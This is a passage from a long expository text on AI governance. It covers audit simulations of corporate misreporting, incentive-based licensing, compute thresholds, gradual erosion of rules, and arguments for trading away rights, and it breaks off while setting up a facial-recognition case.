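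In the rounds it audits, the auditor compares the reported value with the true one and flags the report if

|reported value − true value| > ε + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the reported value, n is the number of cases, and ε is any extra tolerance that the regulator grants. With the factor 1.96, an honest report based on a random sample stays within the margin about 95% of the time.

At a reported value of 0.5 with zero tolerance, the margin for 1,000 cases is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031. For 100 cases it is 0.098. If the company adds 0.05 to the true value, an auditor who checks 1,000 cases catches it, but one who checks 100 accepts the report. The auditor needs at least 385 cases to bring the margin below 0.05 and catch the false improvement. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 9,600 cases. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor would accept the false improvement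 at any sample size.

Burnat and Davidson test five reporting strategies:

- Delay: the company reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it adds 0.05 to the true value every time, as if it had settled on a flattering definition of the measure.
- Cherry-picking: it makes five estimates and reports the highest.
- Attrition: whenever the true value is below 0.40, it reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 0.05.
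- Drift between audits: it reports honestly when it expects an audit and adds 0.05 in all other rounds.

Cherry-picking is the least obviously dishonest of these, because each of the five estimates may come from a different but reasonable way of counting users or defining an error. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so one chosen in advance would be right on average. But the highest of the five is too low only if all five are, which happens one time in 32. With the simulation's typical error of 0.04 per estimate, the highest exceeds the true value by about 0.047 on average. With ten estimates, this bias would grow to about 0.062.

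The auditor also has five policies. It can audit once, audit every third report, or audit four randomly chosen reports whose dates the company knows in advance. Under the fourth policy, it audits every third report and also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, which is suspicion-based, it plans only two audits but audits every later report after seeing a gap above 0.04.

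Burnat and Davidson measure two kinds of harm. Covered exposure is misreporting that affects people included in the report during rounds without an audit. Excluded exposure is misreporting that affects people the company left out of the report, in any round. For each, the simulation multiplies the size of the false improvement by the number of people in each round, then adds up the results. For example, drift with an audit every third round leaves eight rounds without an audit, so with 1,000 people and a false improvement of 0.05, the covered exposure is 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400. These figures don't estimate damage to society, and adding the two would be meaningless because they describe different groups of people.

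Each cell gives two averages over 30 runs. The first is the round in which the auditor first flags a report, where the first report is round 0 and a run without detection counts as 12. The second is covered exposure.

| Company's strategy | One audit | Every third report | Four random, dates known | Every third, at least 500 cases | Suspicion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 / 225 | 6.4 / 163 | 7.2 / 169 | 6.4 / 163 | 8.7 / 164 |
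| Drift | 5.0 / 550 | 2.0 / 400 | 1.3 / 400 | 2.0 / 400 | 4.0 / 200 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 / 507 | 2.7 / 375 | 2.3 / 379 | 2.7 / 375 | 4.4 / 236 |
| Attrition | never / 54 | never / 39 | never / 40 | 2.0 / 39 | never / 20 |
| Drift between audits | never / 550 | never / 400 | never / 400 | never / 400 | never / 500 |

The attrition row comes from runs in which the true value started at 0.30, which gave the company a reason to shrink its sample almost every time. Excluded exposure is 534 throughout that row and zero in the others. When every third report is audited, covered exposure is 39 under attrition, about 90% lower than the 400 under drift. A regulator who watched only the people in the reports would think the problem had nearly disappeared, when the company had stopped counting most people.

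Delay gained the company nothing on average, because the true value was as likely to rise as to fall, but it would help a company whose performance was steadily getting worse. The single audit caught delay in only 8 of the 30 runs.

Auditing more often also produces false accusations. In separate runs with an honest company and ordinary sampling error, four audits flagged the company at least once 16.5% of the time. Raising the factor in the rule from 1.96 to about 2.5 cut this to 4%. But the auditor then caught cherry-picking later, in round 4.2 on average instead of round 2.7.

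### Closing both gaps

A company can avoid detection by this auditor by misreporting when nobody checks, or by offering so few cases that a check proves little. More frequent audits make the first method harder, but not the second. Even an auditor who checked all 12 reports would accept a false improvement of 0.05 every time if each report covered only 100 cases.

Requiring at least 500 cases closes the second gap, because the auditor flags attrition at the first audit. It does not stop a company from supplying 1,000 honest cases whenever an audit is due and misreporting between audits.

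Suspicion-based auditing limits simple drift well. Its first audit comes later than under the every-third-report policy, but the auditor then checks everything, and covered exposure falls to 200. A company that knows the dates of the two planned audits can be honest on both, so the auditor never becomes suspicious. Under attrition, the 0.05 gap exceeds the 0.04 trigger, so the auditor does become suspicious. The covered exposure of 20 is consistent with the auditor then checking every later report. The auditor still flagged none of them, because the gap is smaller than the 0.098 margin for 100 cases. Combining the 500-case minimum with suspicion-based auditing would therefore stop attrition but not drift between known audit dates.

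Keeping the audit dates secret counters that last strategy. In Burnat and Davidson's main runs the random schedule is public, so it is no harder to evade than a regular one. When they keep it private, the company can no longer time its honest reports to match the audits. Suppose the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 reports at random. A company that inflates eight of them escapes only if the auditor picks the other four, a one in 495 chance. A company that inflates only one report still escapes two times in three. Secrecy therefore deters habitual misreporting much better than it deters a single lie at a crucial moment, so a regulator that knows which report matters most should always audit it.

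Secret dates and a minimum sample together would close both gaps in the simulation, at least for false improvements larger than the margin. However, the minimum also flags honest services that have few users, and a company can argue in court that 500 is an arbitrary number. Excluded exposure stays at 534 even when the auditor detects attrition, because detection doesn't add the missing people back to the report.

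The simulation shows that these strategies can work, but finding out how often companies use them would require records of real audits and leaderboards. Burnat and Davidson chose some of the values so that a strategy would take effect, and did not fit them to the behaviour of any platform. With the usual starting value of 0.5, for instance, attrition hardly ever occurs. The simulation also leaves out profits and fines, so it can't predict which strategy a company would prefer. Much of the table follows from the rules by simple arithmetic, but it is useful for ruling out audit designs that would fail even under favourable conditions, such as when the auditor always knows the true value.

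### Tests that unsafe providers would not choose to take

A regulator could make applying for approval unprofitable for companies that expect to fail, instead of trying to catch every bad product. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps its earnings at a level that depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover the fee from any licence, while every compliant provider can expect a profit from at least one.

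In the simplest case, a provider earns the full value of a licence if its model passes and nothing if it fails. Suppose the licence is worth $1 billion and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. An unsafe provider can expect to earn $50 million from applying, so a fee of at least $50 million per attempt removes the incentive. A safe provider with a 90% chance of passing can expect $900 million, so it would still apply. To deter unsafe providers, an unsafe model's chance of passing must be no higher than the fee divided by the maximum earnings. If that chance is 5% and the licence is worth up to $20 million, a fee of $1 million is enough.

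This shifts the burden of proof to the provider, so the regulator doesn't need to see the model's code or training data. It does need a rule that providers can't satisfy by mixing bad models. Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme which deters every non-compliant provider and attracts every compliant one exists only if any random mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. (There is a further technical condition about borderline cases.)

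Checklists often fail this requirement. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10% for each of two groups of users. One model has error rates of 4% and 14%, another has 14% and 4%, and both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random has an error rate of 9% for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues treat this as evasion, since neither model has improved. Users may not be worse off, because each group gets wrong answers only 9% of the time. But a regulator that wants to forbid such mixtures must also reject an honest provider whose single model has a 9% error rate for both groups, since the test results look the same.

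The regulator could solve the mixing problem by using a weighted average instead of a checklist, but this could leave a minority unprotected. If 90% of users belong to the first group, a system with error rates of 8% for that group and 25% for the other averages 9.7% and passes. Issues in Science and Technology advises judging AI systems by several separate measures rather than one overall score. This reveals more, but a pass mark for each measure is harder to enforce through incentives alone.

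In one experiment, Singh and colleagues prohibited three patterns of results and let a provider mix them equally. A regulator who compared the mixture with each prohibited pattern separately granted a licence, but one who also prohibited every mixture did not. Another experiment used photographs of birds for training, with 95% of water birds shown against water, so a model could score well by looking at the background. A model trained to perform well even on unusual combinations of bird and background soon earned the maximum licence value of 250, against a fee of 15, while a model that often relied on the background never recovered its fee.

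These results assume that providers know how good their systems are and care about expected profit. An overconfident company would pay the fee anyway. The scheme also assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use, so it offers no protection against software like Volkswagen's.

### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Some rules, such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, rely on the amount of computation used in training, a proxy that doesn't require testing the model. It is a useful proxy because performance has tended to improve predictably with training computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that regulators can quantify computation, detect it and deny access to it, because few companies make the necessary chips. The same paper warns that developers do not always disclose, or even track, how much they used.

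According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold on training computation works only while dangerous models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Models below the threshold can become dangerous without anyone trying to evade the rule. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, in two years and less after that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

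Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can give a smaller existing model further training, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model use more computation to answer a question. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. None of the rules that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes duties based on computation after training, so the fourth technique avoids the measure entirely.

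The first condition could fail if developers learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters, each below the size that regulators monitor. *The Closing Window* considers several responses, including limiting memory in unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Monitoring smaller clusters would also help, but it would put many more harmless users under surveillance.

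Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American security policy has come to treat computation as the danger itself. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Such systems can be deadly yet fall far below any computation threshold, while a huge model with no military use exceeds it. This is a serious objection to using computation as a general measure of military danger, but it has less force against SB 53, which covers only general-purpose models.

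Gupta and Reddie also think that a threshold is easy to bargain away when the government hasn't defined the harm that the threshold should prevent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months the department announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy rather than new evidence about misuse. But a new administration had taken office in between and might have withdrawn a better-defined rule too.

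How badly a proxy fails depends partly on what a developer must give up to game it. A developer that can stay below a threshold only by releasing a much weaker model has mostly done what the regulator wanted. If it can get nearly the same abilities through cheap further training, the threshold provides very little protection. *Beyond Training* cites defenders of thresholds who accept that regulators also need to test what models can do and monitor them after release. A regulator could use computation to decide which models to examine first, and keep the power to examine smaller models that show signs of danger.

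## Theory: how rules weaken step by step

The EU AI Act's computation threshold could stop covering dangerous models even if the Act's wording stayed the same. Political scientists call this kind of change *drift*. They developed this idea and three related ones to explain how pensions, health insurance and even parliaments could change profoundly even though nobody had managed to abolish them.

### Four kinds of gradual change

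Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that US welfare programmes had come to protect people from a smaller share of the risks they faced. This challenged the view of most researchers at the time that welfare states had largely survived two decades of attempts to cut them. Most US programmes had kept their rules, but jobs and families had become less stable, so the same rules protected people less. This happened partly by accident and partly because opponents deliberately blocked updates. For example, a 1974 law on workplace benefits contained a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which is much easier than passing a new law.

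In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) describe four kinds of change. The table applies them to an imaginary law that requires an outside test of every new AI model before its release.

| Kind of change | What happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The rule stays the same while circumstances change | Companies start to improve models after release, so the tests cover less of what people use |
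| Layering | Lawmakers add rules or exceptions to the old rule | Lawmakers exempt research models, then minor updates, then models for government use |
| Conversion | People put the same words to a new use | The regulator decides that an outside review of the company's own test counts as an outside test |
| Displacement | A new rule replaces the old one, at once or gradually | Lawmakers let companies obtain a certificate instead, and eventually nobody takes the test |

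Conversion can turn a law against its original purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts that organising a union was also "in restraint of trade" (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, *Drift and conversion*, 2015).

But gradual change can also strengthen a rule, so only changes that reduce protection count as rule erosion. Congress deliberately made the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act weak. Officials and civil rights groups then took cases to court, and broad interpretations turned the section into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world, as Mahoney and Thelen recount. Drift can also strengthen a rule. If nobody adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, inflation will slowly bring more developers under the law.

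Opponents of a rule are more likely to replace it openly when few people can block them. When many people can, opponents look for quieter methods, such as drift. Hacker expects drift mostly where a rule leaves officials little discretion, whereas Mahoney and Thelen expect it where officials have a lot, probably because Mahoney and Thelen also count lax enforcement as drift. For instance, some American presidents have enforced the same workplace safety law much more strictly than others. Neither precise nor flexible wording protects a rule by itself, because an exact computation threshold can go out of date and a duty to carry out "appropriate" tests can be laxly enforced.

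### Why small steps meet little resistance

If a legislature revises the testing law five times, and each revision keeps 90% of the law's remaining strength, about 59% of the original strength is left (0.9⁵). No single revision looks like repeal, and supporters can truthfully describe each one as a 10% adjustment.

Fighting even a small revision takes money and attention. Suppose a consumer group values the original law at 100 and a campaign to defend it costs 15. The group would fight a single proposal to remove 41% of the law. But the five revisions reduce the law's value to the group by 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6, so none is worth a campaign on its own. The group could treat the first revision as the start of a series, but it would have to convince its donors that the other four were coming.

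Researchers can miss the pattern too. Streeck and Thelen complained in 2005 that the literature on rich democracies tended to understate change or treat it all as minor adjustment. One remedy is to compare each proposal with the original law instead of the latest version. If a cumulative loss of more than 25% required a full public review, the third revision, which leaves 73% of the original, would trigger one.

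The multiplication is only a rough guide, because a rule's strength is rarely a single number and revisions can overlap. Five exemptions that each cover 10% of models leave 90% of models under the law if they all cover the same ones, but only 50% if none overlap. A single exemption that any company can claim leaves no models under the law.

### When exceptions become the standard

People can also weaken a safety rule without wanting to. In January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the launch had made a disastrous mistake but had not committed misconduct.

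Vaughan called the underlying process the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers found unexpected damage to the seals, reviewed it and accepted the risk, and the shuttle returned safely. When they next found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original standard, so the amount of damage they accepted grew a little each time. NASA followed all its prescribed procedures, according to Astronomy. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so damaged seals did not stand out as a warning.

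Each safe return was weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, though it seemed to confirm it. Shuttles had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight. If the risk of disaster had been one in 25 per flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) finds similar conditions in AI companies, including pressure to release products, false assurance from past success and weakening independent oversight. It also warns that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it. The comparison with Challenger is plausible, but we study that case because it ended in disaster. Organisations also accept many oddities that turn out to be harmless, and a rule against accepting any would have grounded every shuttle. Gradual departures from standards are harder to notice in AI development because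 fewer standards are settled. A developer can reduce this problem by writing down before a test which results would stop a release, and by judging later models against the same list.

### A promise that depends on a rival

Competition can undo a commitment that every company would like to keep. For example, two AI developers, A and B, might each promise a month of outside testing before releasing a model. Each promise lapses if the other company releases a model without testing. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

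| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| A breaks its promise | 8, 2 | 6, 6 |

Both companies do best if both test, which gives each of them 10. A company that stops while its rival tests gets 8, and the rival gets only 2. If A believes that B will keep its promise with probability p, A can expect 10p + 2(1 − p) from testing and 8p + 6(1 − p) from not testing. Testing is better only if p is above two thirds. If A is 60% sure that B will keep its promise, A stops testing, B's promise lapses, and both companies end up with 6.

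More rivals make the promise more fragile. Suppose A has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of testing, and a single untested release reduces A's payoff to 2. The chance that all five test is only 59%, so A stops testing.

The temptation to cheat may also be stronger than in the table. If a company gets 12 instead of 8 when it alone skips testing, it does better by skipping whether or not its rival tests. Both companies then stop testing and get 6 each, although they would get 10 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

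Verification is enough to save the promise when the payoff from being the only one to cheat is 8, because each company only needs to be confident that the other is testing. When that payoff is 12, cheating must also have consequences once discovered, and the lapse clause can provide them. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and B discovers after three months that A has stopped testing. If B then stops too, A earns at an annual rate of 12 for three months and 6 for the other nine, a total of 7.5, compared with 10 if it had kept testing. The lapse clause makes the promise fragile, but it can also deter cheating if companies discover violations quickly and rarely make false accusations. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that a false accusation ends the agreement, the agreement has only a 54% chance of lasting three years.

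Penalties can work even when the companies distrust each other. If the payoff for being the only company to skip testing is 12, testing is always the better choice when the expected penalty for skipping it is more than 4. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 8.

A legal minimum can combine inspections with fines, and it binds even companies that never promised anything. But it doesn't reach developers abroad, and lawmakers can weaken it like any other rule. Not every agreement between rivals is worth saving, because companies that agree to delay their products may just be agreeing not to compete. Someone other than the companies should judge whether the delay protects the public.

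### When precise rules help the wrong people

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how precise rules, which seem to guard against erosion, could backfire after a change of government. A government that uses AI to handle licences, benefits or inspections has to turn broad legal duties into fixed criteria, so that an internal review can either pass or flag each decision. Clear criteria and good records help courts and auditors spot open abuse, but a later government with bad intentions inherits a reliable guide to which decisions will pass review.

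Suppose the new government wants a regulator to harass its opponents' businesses. Its officials can draft an inspection policy, see why the system flags it, reword it and try again. The final policy would be *avoision*, conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In a traditional agency, the officials would have to persuade many people, any of whom might refuse or call a journalist.

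Repeated attempts make this dangerous. If each draft has a 1% chance of passing review, doing real damage and surviving long enough to matter, the chance that at least one of 100 drafts succeeds is 63%. If officials can submit only 20 drafts, that chance falls to 18%.

Peterson combines open and quiet abuse in one formula for the probability that such a government succeeds in removing effective checks on its power:

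F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

Here F₀ is the probability that open abuse succeeds, x is the scale of the AI system, and s is the degree of codification, from 0 to 1. μ₀ represents quiet abuse that doesn't depend on the system. η is larger when safeguards are weak. More codification lowers F₀ but makes quiet abuse easier. The table uses invented values, with F₀ = 0.6 × e^(−3s), μ₀ = 0 and η = 1.

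| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds, x = 0.5 | Either succeeds, x = 0.5 | Either succeeds, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 33% | 47% |
| 1 | 3% | 39% | 41% | 64% |

Some codification helps at either scale, but full codification is worse than half codification, and at the larger scale it is worse than no codification. All these figures assume that a government with bad intentions has already taken office.

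Peterson doesn't recommend keeping worse records, because in the model, records that only help overseers always reduce the risk. The danger comes from criteria that insiders can learn. With complete records but half-standardised criteria, the risk at the smaller scale would be 24%. Governments can also limit how many drafts political leaders may submit, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out policy, and make abusive decisions quicker to reverse. But a crisis may lead a government to automate before these safeguards exist, and later governments may find it too expensive to undo the automation completely.

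Peterson has no data on how often any of this happens. Peterson also assumes that precise criteria leave plenty of grey areas to exploit, but acknowledges that the harmful effect of codification can disappear if clearer rules remove them fast enough.

### When a rule should change

Drift is a good reason to revise rules, because it can weaken a rule that nobody has changed. Another is that early rules rest partly on guesses, as Dickinson points out. Even a long series of cuts can be an improvement. Few supporters of democracy regret that the British House of Lords, once a hereditary chamber of aristocrats, lost powers in 1911, gained members appointed for life in 1958, and later lost most of its hereditary members.

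Four criteria help to distinguish learning from erosion when a rule is loosened: there is new evidence, the reasons are stated, other measures give equal protection, and the decision-maker does not profit from the change. For example, supporters of a proposal to shorten mandatory outside testing of AI models from 30 days to 10 should have evidence that lawmakers lacked when they wrote the rule. They might show that in 40 tests no serious fault took longer than ten days to appear. This is relevant, but if 5% of models had a fault that took longer, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none in 40 tests.

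The decision-maker should publish reasons that others can later check, not a general appeal to competitiveness, which evidence could not refute. For example, if the stated reason is that serious faults appear within ten days and this turns out to be false, the rule could return to 30 days.

Another safeguard, such as a trial release to a small number of closely monitored users, should also replace the protection that the 20 lost days gave. It should be in place before the testing period shrinks, and it should be compared with the original rule, since a series of slightly weaker substitutes could also end at 59%. Sometimes the burdens of the original protection outweighed its benefits, and a legislature may reasonably choose less protection. The legislature should then say so openly and not present the cut as a technical update.

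Whoever decides to change a rule should not profit from the change. A company that loosens its own frontier safety framework always fails this test, however good its reasons, so an outside reviewer should check those reasons. Stricter rules can bring regulators staff and influence, so proposals to tighten a rule deserve similar scrutiny.

A change can miss one of these criteria and still be right. In an emergency, a regulator may have to relax a rule before the evidence is complete. It can then set an expiry date, but this helps only if an extension requires new evidence. In the hypothetical benefits case, the regulator raised the error limit for one year, then renewed the change without checking any files.

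## Theory: how arguments for trading away rights work, and when they fail

A legislature can reasonably weaken a rule whose burdens exceed its benefits. Weakening a right is harder to justify, because a right is supposed to protect a person even when others would gain by ignoring it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much those gains should count.

### Three ways to weigh a right

In the hypothetical benefits case, the ministry abolished the right to have a caseworker review a rejected claim so that it could pay everyone else sooner. Suppose reviews would have restored a $5,000 benefit to each of the 52,000 people the software wrongly rejects every year, or $260 million in total. Faster payment is worth $300 to each of the other 948,000 people with valid claims, or $284 million.

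Utilitarians judge a policy by its effect on total welfare, so for them a right matters only because of its consequences. If these figures were complete, utilitarians would favour abolishing reviews because of the $24 million surplus.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He held that a government may not violate one person's right even to prevent five similar violations, though he left open whether this holds in a catastrophe. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), argued that a right against the government holds even if the majority would be better off without it. He accepted that a government could override a right to prevent a catastrophe or to protect the competing rights of others, but a slightly faster payment does neither. This approach depends heavily on which rights one accepts,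 and Nozick would not have recognised a right to disability benefit.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy took a middle position in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He saw most constitutional rights as principles that the state must fulfil as far as possible, and principles can conflict. The more a measure damages one principle, the more important the other must be. Alexy later expressed this in numbers. In a simplified version, each side's score is

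seriousness of the harm × reliability of the evidence

Seriousness is 1 for a light harm, 2 for a moderate one and 4 for a serious one. Reliability is 1 for solid evidence, ½ for a plausible claim and ¼ for a claim that is not obviously false. Losing a disability benefit scores 4, while waiting a few weeks longer for one scores at most 2, however many people wait. The numbers make the reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to judge which harms are serious.

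Courts that use this kind of balancing usually reach it only at the end of a longer test, known as proportionality:

1. Legal basis: a clear law must allow the restriction.
2. Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve a purpose that can justify limiting the right.
3. Suitability: it must help to achieve that purpose.
4. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would work about as well.
5. Balance: the benefit must justify the loss that remains.

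A restriction has to pass every step, so a large benefit cannot make up for an unnecessary harm. The ministry's plan probably fails the necessity step. If caseworkers handled the incomplete files, which are a fifth of the total, and made no mistakes, the software would wrongly reject about 21,600 people instead of 52,000. Even if nobody with an incomplete file received money any faster, the surplus would rise from $24 million to about $126 million, so a utilitarian who had costed this alternative would also reject the ministry's plan.

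### Lost innovation

When a rule blocks a product, the people who would have benefited seldom find out. If a rule delays a diagnostic tool that would save 1,000 lives a year by six months, 500 people die whom it would have saved, and hardly anyone blames the rule. This is a serious argument for giving up a protection, but its supporters need to show which protection causes the delay and why a quicker form of it would not work.

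In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that good rules often cause little delay. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform, which introduced company fees and fixed deadlines, to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. This shows that a well-funded check can be much faster, though it still takes time. Abiri concedes that bad rules slow companies down. The American banking reforms of 2010, for example, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

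*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study one company that builds a general-purpose model and a second that adapts it for a particular use. Suitable minimum standards for both can make the product safer and better-performing than it would be without regulation, because they commit each company to doing its part. Weak standards that apply only to the second company can make the product less safe, possibly because the first company leaves safety to the second. In this model, safety and performance need not conflict, but a real regulator would still have to find the right standards.

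### A rival country will win

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri says this idea assumes that deregulation would speed up development enough to matter, that the resulting lead would last, and that being first would make the country safer despite the risks of weaker oversight. If each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 34%. That could still justify a sacrifice if it were small and losing the race would be catastrophic.

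Abiri's best evidence is about how long a lead lasts. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU result exaggerates the convergence somewhat, because the best models were approaching full marks, and neither comparison covers systems that companies or armies keep to themselves. Abiri also accepts that even a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence.

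Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri cites this to counter the claim that China has no rules, but it also suggests that rules can slow development.

On security, supporters of the race argument say democracies should build the most powerful systems first so that authoritarian governments do not set the terms. Abiri replies that rivals can copy or steal a model, so a country that skips safeguards may soon face an adversary with the same dangerous system. That risk is a good reason to protect models from theft, but it doesn't prove that a slower country would be safer. Abiri concludes that all three assumptions behind the race argument are false, but shows only that the argument needs evidence its supporters rarely provide.

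For many rights, the argument fails at an earlier step. Letting police scan crowds or denying a benefit claimant a review would do almost nothing to help a company train its next model.

### Emergencies and temporary measures

If police have good reason to think that a bomb will explode within an hour, a judge who needs a day to decide cannot rule in time. In such a case, the law can let the police act first and require a review immediately afterwards. The emergency justifies delaying the review, but not abolishing it or letting the police keep the power once the danger has passed.

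*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, describes how emergency powers outlast emergencies. In the major American crises of the twentieth century, government grew quickly and then shrank, but not all the way back to its earlier path. Higgs compared this to a ratchet. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in wartime, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the country's banks in peacetime. By the end of a crisis, a new power has staff, suppliers and beneficiaries who would lose out if it were repealed, and the public is used to it. If each crisis adds ten powers and the government later repeals seven, five crises leave 15 extra powers.

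The ratchet is only a tendency. Many governments dropped most of their pandemic restrictions, and the contact-tracing app for England and Wales closed in 2023. The effect of a crisis is also hard to separate from other causes of government growth, such as voters' demand for pensions and health care.

A temporary loss of rights can be worthwhile when a trial would produce evidence that nobody could get otherwise. Besides setting an expiry date, the trial's supporters should say in advance what will happen to the equipment and data. A city that has bought 1,000 cameras for a six-month trial saves little by switching them off, so the decision to continue is much easier than the decision to start. Some losses are also permanent, because a person whose facial data is stolen can't replace their face the way they could replace a password.

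### Large totals and consent

Refusing to count small benefits can be callous. A tool that saves ten million patients one minute each saves about 167,000 hours in total. But the total doesn't show who is made worse off, so an honest calculation also includes the loss to the worst-affected people and the total for the best alternative.

Consent is a stronger justification, since adults may give up many protections and it can be disrespectful to stop them. But consent works only if people understand what they are giving up, can refuse without serious loss, and decide only for themselves. A claimant who must accept an automated decision or go without money has no real choice. In public places, consent is nearly impossible to arrange. If 95% of a crowd of 10,000 agree to facial recognition, the cameras still have to scan the other 500 to tell them apart from those who agreed.

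### Why these arguments persuade

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for harm. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let students choose the strength of electric shocks, which nobody received. The students chose stronger shocks for people they had heard described in degrading terms, and when they shared responsibility with others. Bandura eventually listed eight mechanisms, and the table applies five of them to the benefits case.

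| Mechanism | What an official might say |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | Faster payment helps disabled people. |
| Euphemism | The ministry is streamlining appeals. |
| Favourable comparison | The old paper system was worse. |
| Shifting responsibility | The software made the decision. |
| Ignoring consequences | Nobody has complained. |

Some of these statements may be true. Bandura's theory helps explain why an official might accept them without checking, but it can't show that the policy is wrong. The theory applies equally to officials who delay a useful product, because they never meet the patients who needed it.

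### Claims that no right is lost

A company can avoid the question of trade-offs by arguing that its technology already protects the right. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe two ways such claims can weaken oversight. Companies can use them to take an activity outside an existing law, which is a form of avoision, or to persuade lawmakers that a new law is unnecessary or should be voluntary.

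In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data so that Google could learn whether people who saw an online advert later bought the product in a shop. Google said that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information. The encryption protected shoppers' records from exposure, but shoppers might still not want anyone to connect their browsing with their shopping.

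Yew and Judge also examine federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the results. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that techniques like this would make it hard to meet the draft AI Act's requirements on datasets, because the company would not have direct access to the data. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for such techniques. A company should not automatically escape inspection because it chose one of them, even if privacy and inspection do conflict.

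Company safety tests are the clearest example of the second kind of claim. OpenAI described its tests as "science-backed", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2024 that California should not legislate too prescriptively because of the field's "nascency". Yew and Judge see a pattern in which tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support binding law. The two positions can be consistent, since a rough test might be good enough to make a company cautious but too crude to justify a fine. However, that supports a flexible law, such as California's SB 53, rather than no law.

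Yew and Judge do not argue that these techniques are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their evidence rarely shows what the claims achieved. For example, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software, and the final Act included a partial exemption, but the EU might have included it anyway.

### A worked case: facial recognition by police

The EU AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. These systems compare people's faces, or other features such as their gait, with a database as they walk past. The Act's 2024 text, published by the Council of the EU, warns that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining demonstrations. It also mentions biased errors and the lack of time to correct them.

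The exceptions came from a political bargain. A 2021 working paper from the Council of the EU listed three absolute bans and a fourth, on live identification, that was not absolute. The European Parliament backed a full ban in June 2023 (Biometric Update, *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*), but later considered allowing limited use in return for concessions elsewhere (Biometric Update, *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*). A bargain can still produce a proportionate rule, so the exceptions need to be judged on their merits.

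Suppose that police want to scan faces at three railway stations for 48 hours to find an abducted child.

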